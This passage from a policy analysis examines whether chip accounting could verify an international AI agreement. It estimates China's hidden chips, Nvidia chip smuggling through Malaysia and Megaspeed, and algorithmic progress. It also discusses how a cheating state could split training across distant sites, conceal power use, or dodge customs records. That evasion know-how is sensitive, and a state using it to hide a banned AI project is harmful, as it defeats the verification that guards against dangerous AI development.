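| Lawful imports | 395,000–570,000 | 175,000 |
| Domestic output | 560,000–1.1 million | 540,000 |
| Diverted imports | 290,000–1.6 million | 1.3 million |
| All three together | | about 1.4 million |

The last row is the square root of the sum of the squared widths, which is correct if the errors are independent. The result is approximate because the smuggling estimate has a long upper tail, which a bell curve lacks. Still, with public data, China could hide about as many chips as it declares before accounting alone would reliably detect them.

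The illustrative error of 60,000 chips looks optimistic, because public estimates are about that accurate for lawful sales alone, the best-documented part of the balance. For the whole balance, the smallest detectable stock is about 1.4 million chips. Halving the uncertainty about smuggling would reduce it to about 870,000, while perfect records of lawful imports would hardly change it. Even if the delegates knew exactly how many chips smugglers had delivered, it would still be about 570,000, nearly all of it due to uncertainty about domestic output.

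Order books and intelligence should give governments narrower intervals than these. But concentrated manufacture helps them most with the errors that are already small, and helps less with smuggled chips, because the makers lose track of those after the sale.

The bell curve also doesn't account for calculation mistakes. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had not been properly subtracting Oracle's Nvidia chips from the group of "other" owners. This inflated that group, and the world total, by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. A similar mistake in a national balance would look just like a large hidden stock, so each side would want to check the other's arithmetic before making an accusation.

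### Chips sold before any register existed

One objection is that accounting would start too late. Millions of AI chips are already in use, and Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that nobody seems to have tracked them centrally. A register that begins with next year's production would miss all of them.

But sellers kept records even though no register existed. The opening stock is the result of an earlier balance, so the delegates can reconstruct it by starting from a date when the state had hardly any AI chips. For China, they would not have to go back very far, because Nvidia released the A100 in 2020. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers lawfully bought about 198,000 A100s before the export controls of October 2022. Its figures for these and a few AMD chips are its least certain for lawful imports. They are also among the least important, because the A100s amount to only about 62,000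 H100-equivalents. If the true number were twice as high, the error would be less than a tenth of the median estimate for smuggling.

Epoch AI's estimates omit older chips because they begin in 2022 for Nvidia and in 2024 for Huawei. But the newest chips in China's opening stock, which smugglers brought in during 2024 and 2025, are the hardest to estimate. Starting the accounting earlier would have helped with those only if it had also prevented the smuggling.

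An old stock of hidden chips matters less as the world's computing capacity grows. If the capacity that chipmakers sell keeps doubling every nine months, today's chips will make up about a sixteenth of the total in three years. But this helps only with an agreement concerned with a state's share of the world's computing. Under a rule like MIRI's, which forbids even 17 unmonitored H100s in one place, an old hidden stock remains a violation however many new chips the world makes. An agreement that slowed chip production would also make the old stock's share shrink more slowly.

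Scher and Thiergart propose an opening declaration of existing chips, which inspectors would check by looking for a random sample of the expected chips at each site. They think this could bring a "significant fraction" of existing chips under monitoring, given strong political will and new laws. Even if that fraction were 90%, a state with 2 million H100-equivalents would still have 200,000 outside monitoring.

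Smuggled chips might be easier to declare than expected. Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China, according to Epoch AI, so their owners have little reason to hide them from their own government. Beijing could probably find many of them by asking the owners. But if it declared the chips with serial numbers, American officials could trace them to their original buyers and close the smuggling routes. An amnesty would remove the penalty for chips already in China, but American officials could still use the serial numbers to close the routes.

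### Checking chip counts against memory, packaging and lithography

Each AI chip uses known amounts of several components, so component records can provide a second count. This is one of the stated purposes of Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. The method multiplies the number of chips by what each one needs, then allows for those that fail during production. Working backwards gives the most chips that a supply of components could have produced:

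- from memory: total memory ÷ memory per chip × the share of chips that survive packaging
- from packaging: packaging wafers × chips per wafer × the share that survive packaging
- from processors: logic wafers × chips per wafer × the share of dies that work × the share that survive packaging

A finished chip needs all three, so the lowest of these numbers is the limit.

Memory is often the most useful input for checking how many AI chips are made in China. The industry research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the memory Chinese companies stockpiled in late 2024 included around 7 million stacks that Samsung exported in December alone. Epoch AI notes that Huawei's Ascend 910B uses four stacks, so those exports were enough for at most 1.75 million chips of that type, or about 590,000 H100-equivalents at ChinaTalk's conversion rate. The actual number of chips could be far lower, because companies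 can store memory or use it in other products, but it could not be higher without another source of memory.

The supply of processor dies sets a much looser limit. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. If it used all of them for Ascend dies, it could make tens of millions a year. SMIC also makes other products, so a record of its total wafer output would hardly narrow down the number of AI chips.

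Packaging records are most informative when capacity is scarce. Epoch AI estimates that the four big American designers used 98% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025, which left almost no room for a large unknown customer. TSMC then expanded, and the four designers' estimated share fell to between 83% and 86% for the rest of 2025. Over the whole year, the unexplained capacity was roughly 80,000 wafers, about as many as Google used for all its TPUs. An outsider cannot tell how much of that capacity was idle, but TSMC could tell from its own order book.

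Some checks on Epoch AI's estimates have come out well. When the US government restricted exports of the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. Epoch AI divided this by its estimate of what each chip cost to make and got 600,000 to 700,000 chips, the same range as independent reports. Its estimate of Nvidia's packaging use in 2024 was within 3% of one by the bank JP Morgan, although JP Morgan's figure for Google in 2025 was almost a fifth higher. Analysts often draw on the same disclosures and industry gossip, so close agreement may make their estimates look more reliable than they are, and even agreement to within 3% would not reveal a diversion of 1% of chips.

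Component records cannot identify smuggled chips, the largest source of error in China's balance. A smuggled Nvidia B200 uses the same memory and packaging as one sold to a data centre in Texas, and Nvidia recorded both as sales, so component records can confirm how many B200s exist but not who has each one. They are much more useful for checking China's domestic chip output, especially while the components come from abroad. Epoch AI expects China to produce more of its own high-bandwidth memory by 2028, and foreign records will not cover that supply.

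Lithography records can help show whether a state has a secret advanced chip plant. ASML knows how many extreme ultraviolet machines it has built and who bought them. If all of them are at known plants, a secret plant cannot be using one. The number of machines is weak evidence of the number of AI chips, though, because the same machines also make phone processors. SMIC already makes Ascend dies without extreme ultraviolet machines, using older lithography equipment that is more widespread and harder to track. A complete register of ASML's most advanced machines would therefore do little to reduce uncertainty about China's domestic output.

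## The view that the limit is real but temporary

Suppose the delegates show that the invented state has at most 50,000 undeclared chips. Whether this reassures them depends on how many chips a dangerous AI project needs. If a project needs a million, the state cannot be running one in secret, but if it needs 20,000, the state could be running two.

People who make the closing-window argument accept that concentrated manufacture limits hidden stocks, but they expect the limit to stop being useful. Scher and colleagues believe their draft agreement would be "technically sufficient if implemented today", but that advances in AI, or changes in how developers build it, would weaken the agreement. They also worry that the supply chain will become less concentrated, that hardware will spread, and that AI systems will speed up AI research in rapid feedback loops.

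The argument depends on how many chips a dangerous project needs and how many a state could hide. The number needed falls as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing. The number a state could hide rises with its total stock. If chip accounting has a 5% error, a state could hide 100,000 chips in a stock of 2 million, or 1 million in a stock of 20 million. Once a state could hide more chips than a dangerous project needs, nobody can rule out such a project by counting chips. Training across many sites would also let the state use its hidden chips without putting them all in one conspicuous building.

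If a state's stock of computing power grew 2.5-fold a year for five years, in line with global chip sales in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the same percentage error would leave room for almost 100 times as much hidden computing power as it does now.

### From chips to training runs

The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations that the chips perform:

training computation = chips × effective operations per second × seconds

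An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second at its peak, but chips spend much of a training run waiting for data or for each other. The examples below assume 10¹⁵ effective operations per second, or half the peak, which is optimistic. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) assumes 30% of the peak for one of the largest data centres. At that rate, the same chips would perform 40% fewer operations than in these examples.

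| H100-equivalents | Time | Operations | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 week | 10²² | Runs above this size need approval under the draft by Scher and colleagues |
| 5,000 | 100 days | 4.3 × 10²⁵ | About twice GPT-4 |
| 290,000 | 100 days | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | About five times Grok 4 |

The draft by Scher and colleagues limits clusters outside monitored facilities to 16 H100-equivalents and bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Sixteen H100s could pass the draft's approval threshold in a week but would need about two years to reach the ban. However, the limit applies to each cluster separately, and a hundred clusters of 16 working together could reach 10²⁴ operations in a week.

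Scher and Thiergart worry about small sites like the one in the 5,000-chip case. Such a site could train a model on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, in about seven weeks. The 290,000 H100-equivalents are the low end of Epoch AI's range for chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Used together, they could perform a training run far larger than the largest known one, xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations according to Epoch AI.

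More recent runs may be larger. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports that, according to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, the run for GPT-6 Astra was the company's first on more than 100,000 processors. These were Nvidia Blackwell chips, each of which performs more than twice as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so the cluster probably had over 200,000 H100-equivalents. The chip count alone does not determine the size of the run, which also depends on how long the chips ran and how well OpenAI used them.

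By the same formula, a run the size of Grok 4 needs about 58,000 H100s for 100 days. The 50,000 hidden chips in the invented case could finish it in under four months. With public data, accounting alone would reliably detect a hidden stock in China only if it held at least about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, 24 times what that run needs. If a model like Grok 4 is already dangerous enough to ban, the window has closed for anyone who relies on public data. The window is still open only if governments have much better records than the public does, or if the first truly dangerous system needs far more computing than Grok 4, and nobody knows how much that system would need.

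A state can also make up for a lack of chips by training for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in the size of training runs since 2018 to longer training times. With 5,000 chips, a run the size of Grok 4's would take a little over three years. A company wouldn't wait that long, because competitors with newer chips and better methods would overtake it. But a state that cheats on an agreement might wait if the agreement has stopped everyone else.

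These figures cover only the final training run, and developers also need chips for experiments. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* suggests that OpenAI probably used more computing to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final run was smaller. A secret project that tried something new would therefore need more chips than the formula gives, though one that copied a published method could skip many of the experiments.

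### How fast the computing requirement falls

Algorithmic progress here means that developers need less computation to train a model to a given level of capability. Scher and Thiergart use a rate of about a threefold reduction per year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024.

Several other estimates are similar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found gains of roughly 2 to 6 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources whose figures imply that the requirement halves every six to eight months. One of these, *The Price of Progress* (2025), estimates gains of about 3 times a year from the price of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score, after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between companies. This is only indirect evidence about training,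 since a model can become cheaper to run without becoming cheaper to train.

Other estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review from February 2026, gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The published estimates in the review range from about 1.1 to 300. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its figure on how quickly later models matched earlier ones with less compute.

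Much of the disagreement comes from a shortage of data. MIRI's method is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with successively less computing, and measure how fast the requirement fell. Only a few models are available for each level, and developers often don't disclose how much computing they used. A similar comparison in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) produced estimates from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10. The paper calls the method "quite unreliable".

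Statistical models can use more of the data, but they need stronger assumptions. One model in Epoch AI's review assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill argues that this assumption could bias the estimated growth rate in either direction, and that true growth might be up to nine times slower.

Researchers also disagree about what they are measuring. Some of the gains probably come from better training data rather than better algorithms, and some of that data comes from larger models. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training computation. A secret project could use distillation to catch up with existing models with little computation, but it could not distil a model that nobody has built. The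 highest estimates therefore seem more relevant to an agreement that tries to stop today's capabilities from spreading than to one that tries to prevent new ones.

The table shows how many H100s a state would need to match Grok 4 in 100 days if each rate continued.

| Yearly reduction in computing | Now | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 58,000 | 29,000 | 7,200 | 1,800 |
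| 3 times | 58,000 | 19,000 | 2,100 | 240 |
| 10 times | 58,000 | 5,800 | 58 | Less than 1 |

The last figure is absurd, which shows how risky it is to extend these rates over five years. Developers may make large gains in mathematics one year and in programming the next, but multiplying the two overstates the progress in either. But even the slowest rate in the table supports the closing-window argument. After about three and a half years of progress at 2 times a year, 5,000 hidden chips could train a model to match Grok 4 in 100 days.

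Small projects may benefit less than large ones from better algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the most important advances save more computing in larger training runs. For a run of 10¹⁶ operations, the gain over ten years might be only 20-fold, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for a similar period. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that at 10¹⁸ operations, efficiency doubled about every 13 months, almost entirely because of the move to the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

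But these runs are tiny compared with anything an agreement would regulate. Sixteen H100s could perform 10¹⁸ operations in about a minute. They would need about ten weeks to perform 10²³ operations, and at that scale the same study's results imply a rate of 2.23 times a year, according to Epoch AI. That rate is an extrapolation, because the study's largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ operations.

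If the finding holds, an agreement that stopped larger training runs would also slow algorithmic progress, because part of the measured progress came from applying a few old ideas at ever larger scale. The draft by Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better AI algorithms as well. If everyone obeyed, the number of chips needed would stay near the figure in the "Now" column, but a state willing to hide 50,000 chips would probably be willing to hide some researchers too.

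### Training across distant sites

Chips in an ordinary training run exchange data after every step, so developers prefer to keep them close together. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that this made large data centres an attractive target for regulation, because they are easy to detect and only a few organisations own them. Newer methods let distant sites exchange data much less often. In a method called DiLoCo, training works like this:

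1. Each site receives a full copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy for many steps without contacting the others.
3. The sites pool the changes they have made and use them to update the shared model.
4. Each site continues from the updated model.

The original DiLoCo experiments ran up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance, according to Epoch AI. The loss grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight reduces performance as much as cutting training computation by a factor of 1.5. If that trend continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a single site to reach the same performance.

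On the same trend, a training run split across 20 sites would need about 1.8 times as much compute as one in a single data centre. Scher and Thiergart use 20 sites of 5,000 H100s each as an example of how a state could split up a large training run. In 100 days, those 100,000 chips could perform 8.6 × 10²⁶ operations, equivalent to about 4.8 × 10²⁶ in a single data centre, or nearly the compute used to train Grok 4. Scher and Thiergart say that an extra cost of 30% would be well within the budget of a state that wanted to cheat. An extra 80% would be a greater burden, but it seems unlikely to deter a government that had already decided to break an agreement.

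Google's latest results suggest that the penalty may be smaller. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) let each group of chips run at its own speed, so that a slow or broken group doesn't hold up the rest. With eight groups, they matched the performance of ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). The method also worked with two generations of Google's TPUs in the same run, even though the slowest groups ran 18% behind the fastest. That would help a state with a mix of smuggled and domestic chips.

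In a separate test, Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, describes this bandwidth as relatively achievable with existing connections between data centres. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional training. Looking for unusual network traffic may therefore be a poor way to detect a distributed project.

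These experiments were all far smaller than a leading training run. One of the longest runs in the paper trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens (fragments of text or images). By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 3 × 10²² operations, less than one ten-thousandth of the number used to train Grok 4. Douillard and colleagues used only about a thousand real chips and simulated larger numbers of them. Still, the method's disadvantage relative to ordinary training shrinks as models grow, which makes it more likely to work at the scale of a hidden project.

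Volunteers who pool computers over the internet face a harder problem, since home connections are slow and the computers come and go. By late 2025, their largest runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations, roughly a thousandth of the largest runs by leading companies. Runs of that size would need approval under the draft by Scher and colleagues, but they fall below its threshold for a ban. These projects have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, but Epoch AI doubts that they will gather enough chips to catch up with the leaders this decade. A state with 20 data centres and its own fibre-optic cables doesn't have the volunteers' difficulty. The chip balance still matters because such a state's main problem is getting the chips.

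### Detecting sites by their power use

Scher and Thiergart estimate that a data centre with 5,000 H100s draws only about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and a state could put its chips in one of those. Over 80% of the electricity that data centres used in 2024 went to work other than AI, so high consumption is weak evidence of AI chips.

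Cooling equipment might be more revealing, because some of the newest chips need liquid cooling. However, some H100s use air, and Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could hide the difference. A state could also avoid the public grid by using naval reactors. The United States has at least 100, each able to produce tens of megawatts of electricity or more. Scher and Thiergart think secretly powering a distributed project would be feasible for a state, though not trivial.

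Detection will get harder as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart estimate that performance per watt improves by about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, computing that now takes 6 megawatts would take about 0.6 megawatts in five years, far less than the power used by the smallest sites that Koopmanschap and Barten's image classifier could find.

Large sites are much easier to find from their power use. At the same rate per chip, 290,000 H100s in one place would draw about 350 megawatts, which would be very hard to hide. A state could split them among 58 sites of 5,000, but every additional site needs staff, deliveries and a fast network connection. Dispersal makes the chips harder to find by satellite but gives whistleblowers and foreign intelligence services more chances to expose them, and it is not obvious which effect is larger.

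### Why the limit might last longer

The leading developers keep adding chips, and they also benefit from the better algorithms that the closing-window argument assumes will make a hidden stock more dangerous. Training computation for the largest models has grown about 5-fold a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that if this continues, developers could use about 3,000 times as much in 2030. A hidden stock of 290,000 H100-equivalents, running for 100 days, could now perform about five times the operations used to train Grok 4. After five years of such growth, the same stock could perform in 100 days only about 1/600 of the operations in the largest training run.

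The largest sites show the same trend. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. It also finds that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, writes that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should be able to complete over 225 GPT-4-scale training runs each month by the end of 2027. A hidden site with 5,000 H100s could complete about two such runs in 100 days.

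Scher and Thiergart recognise this "performance effect", in which whoever has the most computing is likely to have the most capable AI, even when everyone can use the same algorithms. If an agreement aims only to stop a state from secretly taking the lead, the delegates can therefore tolerate a hidden stock of chips that is small compared with the leaders' stocks.

A state might add to its hidden stock each year, but if the stock grew only as fast as chip sales, at 2.5 times a year, it would fall behind leading training runs that grow 5 times a year. That gap cannot widen forever. The top developers have been increasing their share of the world's AI computing, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* says that their growth could slow once they depend more directly on total chip production.

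A state also needs chips to run a model after training it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. During that year, roughly half of its computing went to running models for its users, who now number about a billion. A state with 5,000 hidden chips might train a capable model, but it could not run it for that many users or replace a large part of its workforce with AI.

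How much this limits the danger depends on what the state wants to do. Finding flaws in another country's software might take relatively few copies of a model. A state could also try to run the model on its declared chips and disguise this as permitted work. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights of dangerous models (the files that contain what a model has learned) in a few closely monitored data centres, but this wouldn't help with a model that inspectors don't know about.

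The distinction between training and running models is also becoming less clear. Developers now improve many models by having them attempt large numbers of problems and rewarding the successful attempts. According to Epoch AI, in one such project, INTELLECT-2, the computers that generated the attempts used four times as much computing as those that updated the model, and were spread over more than 800 locations or machines. This kind of training needs many chips, but they don't have to be close together.

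### When the window closes

If an agreement stops the leaders from growing, a hidden stock of chips no longer falls behind. The draft by Scher and colleagues would create this situation, so their concern about delay is reasonable. Five thousand hidden chips would be a minor worry today but a serious one after a halt, because the cheat would be training larger models and looking for better algorithms while everyone else had stopped.

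Their ban is so strict, however, that a chip balance could never show full compliance. A state needs only about 116 H100s to perform 10²⁴ operations in 100 days, and no plausible balance for a large country will be accurate to within 116 chips. Accounting can only put an upper bound on the size of a violation. It could rule out a large secret project, though not a small one, and the opportunity to do so closes over time.

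A ban on training runs above a higher fixed threshold is easier to check. Reaching 10²⁶ operations in 100 days takes about 11,600 H100s, however good the algorithms are. But better algorithms make runs below the threshold more dangerous. If the compute needed for a given capability fell 3-fold a year, the parties would have to lower the threshold to about 4 × 10²³ after five years to keep the same capabilities out of reach. A state could then break the rule in 100 days with fewer than 50 H100s. The parties would therefore need a more accurate count of chips every year, even as growing stocks made the count less accurate.

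The critics of the closing-window argument have a stronger case if an agreement applies only to the largest systems and the threshold rises as those systems grow. A run of 10²⁸ operations in 100 days would take nearly 1.2 million H100s. The same run would take more than a year on 290,000 hidden H100s, and after a few increases in the threshold, that many chips would be too few to matter. Such an agreement could work with a rough chip balance for a long time, but it would do nothing about a state that secretly trained a smaller model capable of serious harm.

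An early agreement has a lasting advantage only if it slows improvements in algorithms or growth in chip stocks, or if it starts accounting for chips while the existing stock is still small. Signing early does not by itself prolong the limit, because both trends can continue afterwards. The draft by Scher and colleagues would restrict research and track new chips as the plants make them. An agreement that only counted chips at declared sites would gain much less from an early start.

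## How well sellers' records follow chips after sale

Smuggling is the largest source of error in a chip balance for China. The US Commerce Department began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Since then, American officials have tried to trace these chips without the consent of whoever ends up with them, in the largest trial of this approach so far. Officials could demand sellers' records, prosecutors could make arrests, and reporters in several countries searched for the chips themselves. Verifiers of an agreement would start with much the same tools.

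### Estimating how many chips smugglers brought in

In April 2026, Epoch AI published a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, which combines two calculations. One estimates how many chips left lawful supply chains (diversion), and the other estimates how many chips dealers sold in China (resale). The two totals should roughly agree, because every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain and then reach a buyer in China.

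For diversion, it listed 12 cases from 2024 and 2025, using indictments and press investigations. Two of them, involving servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro and chips bought by the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, account for about nine-tenths of the computing capacity. A simplified version of the calculation goes like this:

1. The 12 cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents of allegedly diverted or missing chips.
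2. Some of these chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers did, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. The middle of each range leaves about 190,000.
3. Some reports may be wrong or exaggerated. Epoch AI's median assumption is that 80% of the reported volume is accurate, which leaves about 150,000.
4. Investigators miss most smuggling. Epoch AI's median assumption is that they detect about 25% of it, so the total is four times as large, or about 600,000.

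Epoch AI's actual model repeats the calculation many times with random values from each range, and its median is about 530,000.

The detection rate matters more than any other number here, but nobody has measured it for chips, so Epoch AI based its estimate on other crimes. It puts detection at 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It expects a higher rate for chips than for drug smuggling, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can go back through the earlier deals. Its 90% range for the rate is 10% to 80%. With 150,000 H100-equivalents detected, a 10% rate implies a total of 1.5 million and an 80% rate implies about 190,000. A note in the same report puts the upper end of the detection range at 60%, which would imply a total of 250,000.

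To estimate resale, Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. In mid-2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors that claimed to sell restricted chips but spoke to only 25, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to but spoke to only 11. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025, with a typical dealer selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, a nearly sixtyfold range. It then adds about a fifth for chips that buyers obtain without a dealer.

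| Calculation | Evidence | Main source of uncertainty | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Indictments and press investigations | Share of smuggling that investigators detect | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Resale | Press reports about dealers in China | Number of dealers and chips sold by each | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | Weighted average of the two | | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

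Epoch AI gives diversion more weight because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is still closer to the resale figure because both distributions have long upper tails and averaging them raises the median.

Averaging also narrows the interval, because a high value from one calculation is often averaged with a low value from the other. This is reasonable if the two methods' errors are unrelated and tend to cancel. But if one method is about right and the other is badly off, and nobody knows which, the interval should be roughly 200,000 to 2 million. Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the true total is above 300,000. Its own model supports less confidence, since the diversion calculation alone gives a 5% chance that the total is below 180,000. The delegates should therefore be careful about treating 290,000 as a minimum.

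Cases made public since April show how slowly evidence of smuggling emerges. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged the owner of the supplier Earthmade Computer with conspiring to smuggle more than $300 million of servers to China. The shipments allegedly took place in 2023 and 2024, according to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*. If a two-year delay is normal, many cases from 2025 have not yet come to light.

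The technology publication The Information made a much larger allegation, that a network of companies had moved about 240,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* notes that Reuters could not verify this. The chips were reportedly H100s, H200s and some A100s, so the known total nearly doubles if the report is true and doesn't overlap with the 12 cases. The estimate of all smuggling might still not double, because the new case could also mean that investigators eventually detect more than 25% of it.

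### Other estimates of smuggling

Two earlier estimates are lower than Epoch AI's but well within its interval. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated smuggling in 2024 for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. ChinaTalk extended their work to 2025.

| Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 2024 | 2025 | Total | 90% interval for the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | | | |
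| ChinaTalk, building on CNAS | | 312,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

(The yearly medians don't add up to the median of the total, which is normal for lopsided distributions.)

The gap is smaller in numbers of chips, at about 378,000 for CNAS and ChinaTalk together and 466,000 for Epoch AI. Much of the remaining difference comes from assumptions about which chip models were smuggled. Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, partly because the Financial Times found that Blackwells were the most sought-after chips on the Chinese market.

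These three estimates agree, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk projected its 2025 figure from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI's resale calculation uses the CNAS ranges for the number of dealers and their sales. Only the diversion calculation has a separate origin, and it depends on the borrowed detection rate.

### Comparing customs records from both sides of a border

Governments can also look for smuggling by comparing two countries' records of the same trade. A server shipped from Malaysia to China should appear as an export in Malaysian records and an import in Chinese ones. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, whereas Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI considers the pattern consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

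The Supermicro case implies a price of about $31,000 per chip. At that price and with the same mix of models, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 100,000 chips, or 180,000 H100-equivalents. That would be over a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling, passing through just one country. But the comparison cannot show what was in the servers. Such gaps can also have innocent causes, such as when goods pass through a free-trade zone and only one country counts them.

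Some shippers also describe their goods falsely. In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 30 servers with advanced AI chips at Kuala Lumpur's airport. The servers had been declared as electrical components, according to the Associated Press's *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). The officers linked the shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including one in June that involved 72 servers.

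Imports into Malaysia are also hard to interpret. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion worth of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, compared with $3.4 million in March 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. These systems could have been intended for new Malaysian data centres or for onward shipment to another country.

C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched only for records that explicitly mention restricted chips (C4ADS 2026). It traced 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, less than half a percent of the Malaysian gap. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the number of diverted chips. This kind of search gives fairly solid evidence, but about very few chips. Comparing national totals identifies billions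 of dollars' worth of servers without showing whether they contain restricted chips.

### Megaspeed's missing processors

The Megaspeed case is the closest thing yet to a public comparison of the chips a single buyer imported with the chips at its sites. Megaspeed was founded in 2023 and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg found from trade records that it had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, containing at least 136,000 processors. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 processors at Megaspeed's sites.

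136,000 imported − 86,000 catalogued = 50,000 not located

More than a third of the processors were therefore missing from the catalogue. They could have been in transit, in storage, at sites Nvidia had not visited, with another lawful owner, or in China. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that anywhere from none to all 50,000 went to China. Most of them seem to be Blackwells, so together they amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents. This single customer adds that much uncertainty to China's balance.

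Megaspeed rented much of its equipment to the Chinese company Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. US rules generally allowed Chinese customers to rent chips located outside China, so Alibaba's use of the equipment is not evidence that anyone moved the chips to China.

US authorities opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to the company, and a month later Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, so they now need licences, which the department will normally refuse.

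*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's filing refers only to a "significant risk" that the blacklisted companies are or could become involved in diversion. The blacklisting is therefore not a finding that Megaspeed smuggled anything. The Justice Department is running a criminal investigation but has not charged Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. Alibaba, which owns one of the other listed companies, called that company's listing "erroneous".

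Eighteen months passed between the request for Nvidia's records and the US blacklisting of Megaspeed. Senator Pete Ricketts complained about the delay, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). At the recent growth rate, the capacity chipmakers sell each quarter would have quadrupled in that time.

Nvidia's order records were not enough to follow Megaspeed's purchases either, because many Nvidia chips reach customers through server makers such as Taiwan's Gigabyte. Shipping records reviewed by Reuters show Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary importing Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026 from suppliers that included a Gigabyte unit, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. Some of this hardware therefore arrived after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed.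 Gigabyte declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer. To account for one buyer's chips, verifiers would need records from every server maker that might have supplied it.

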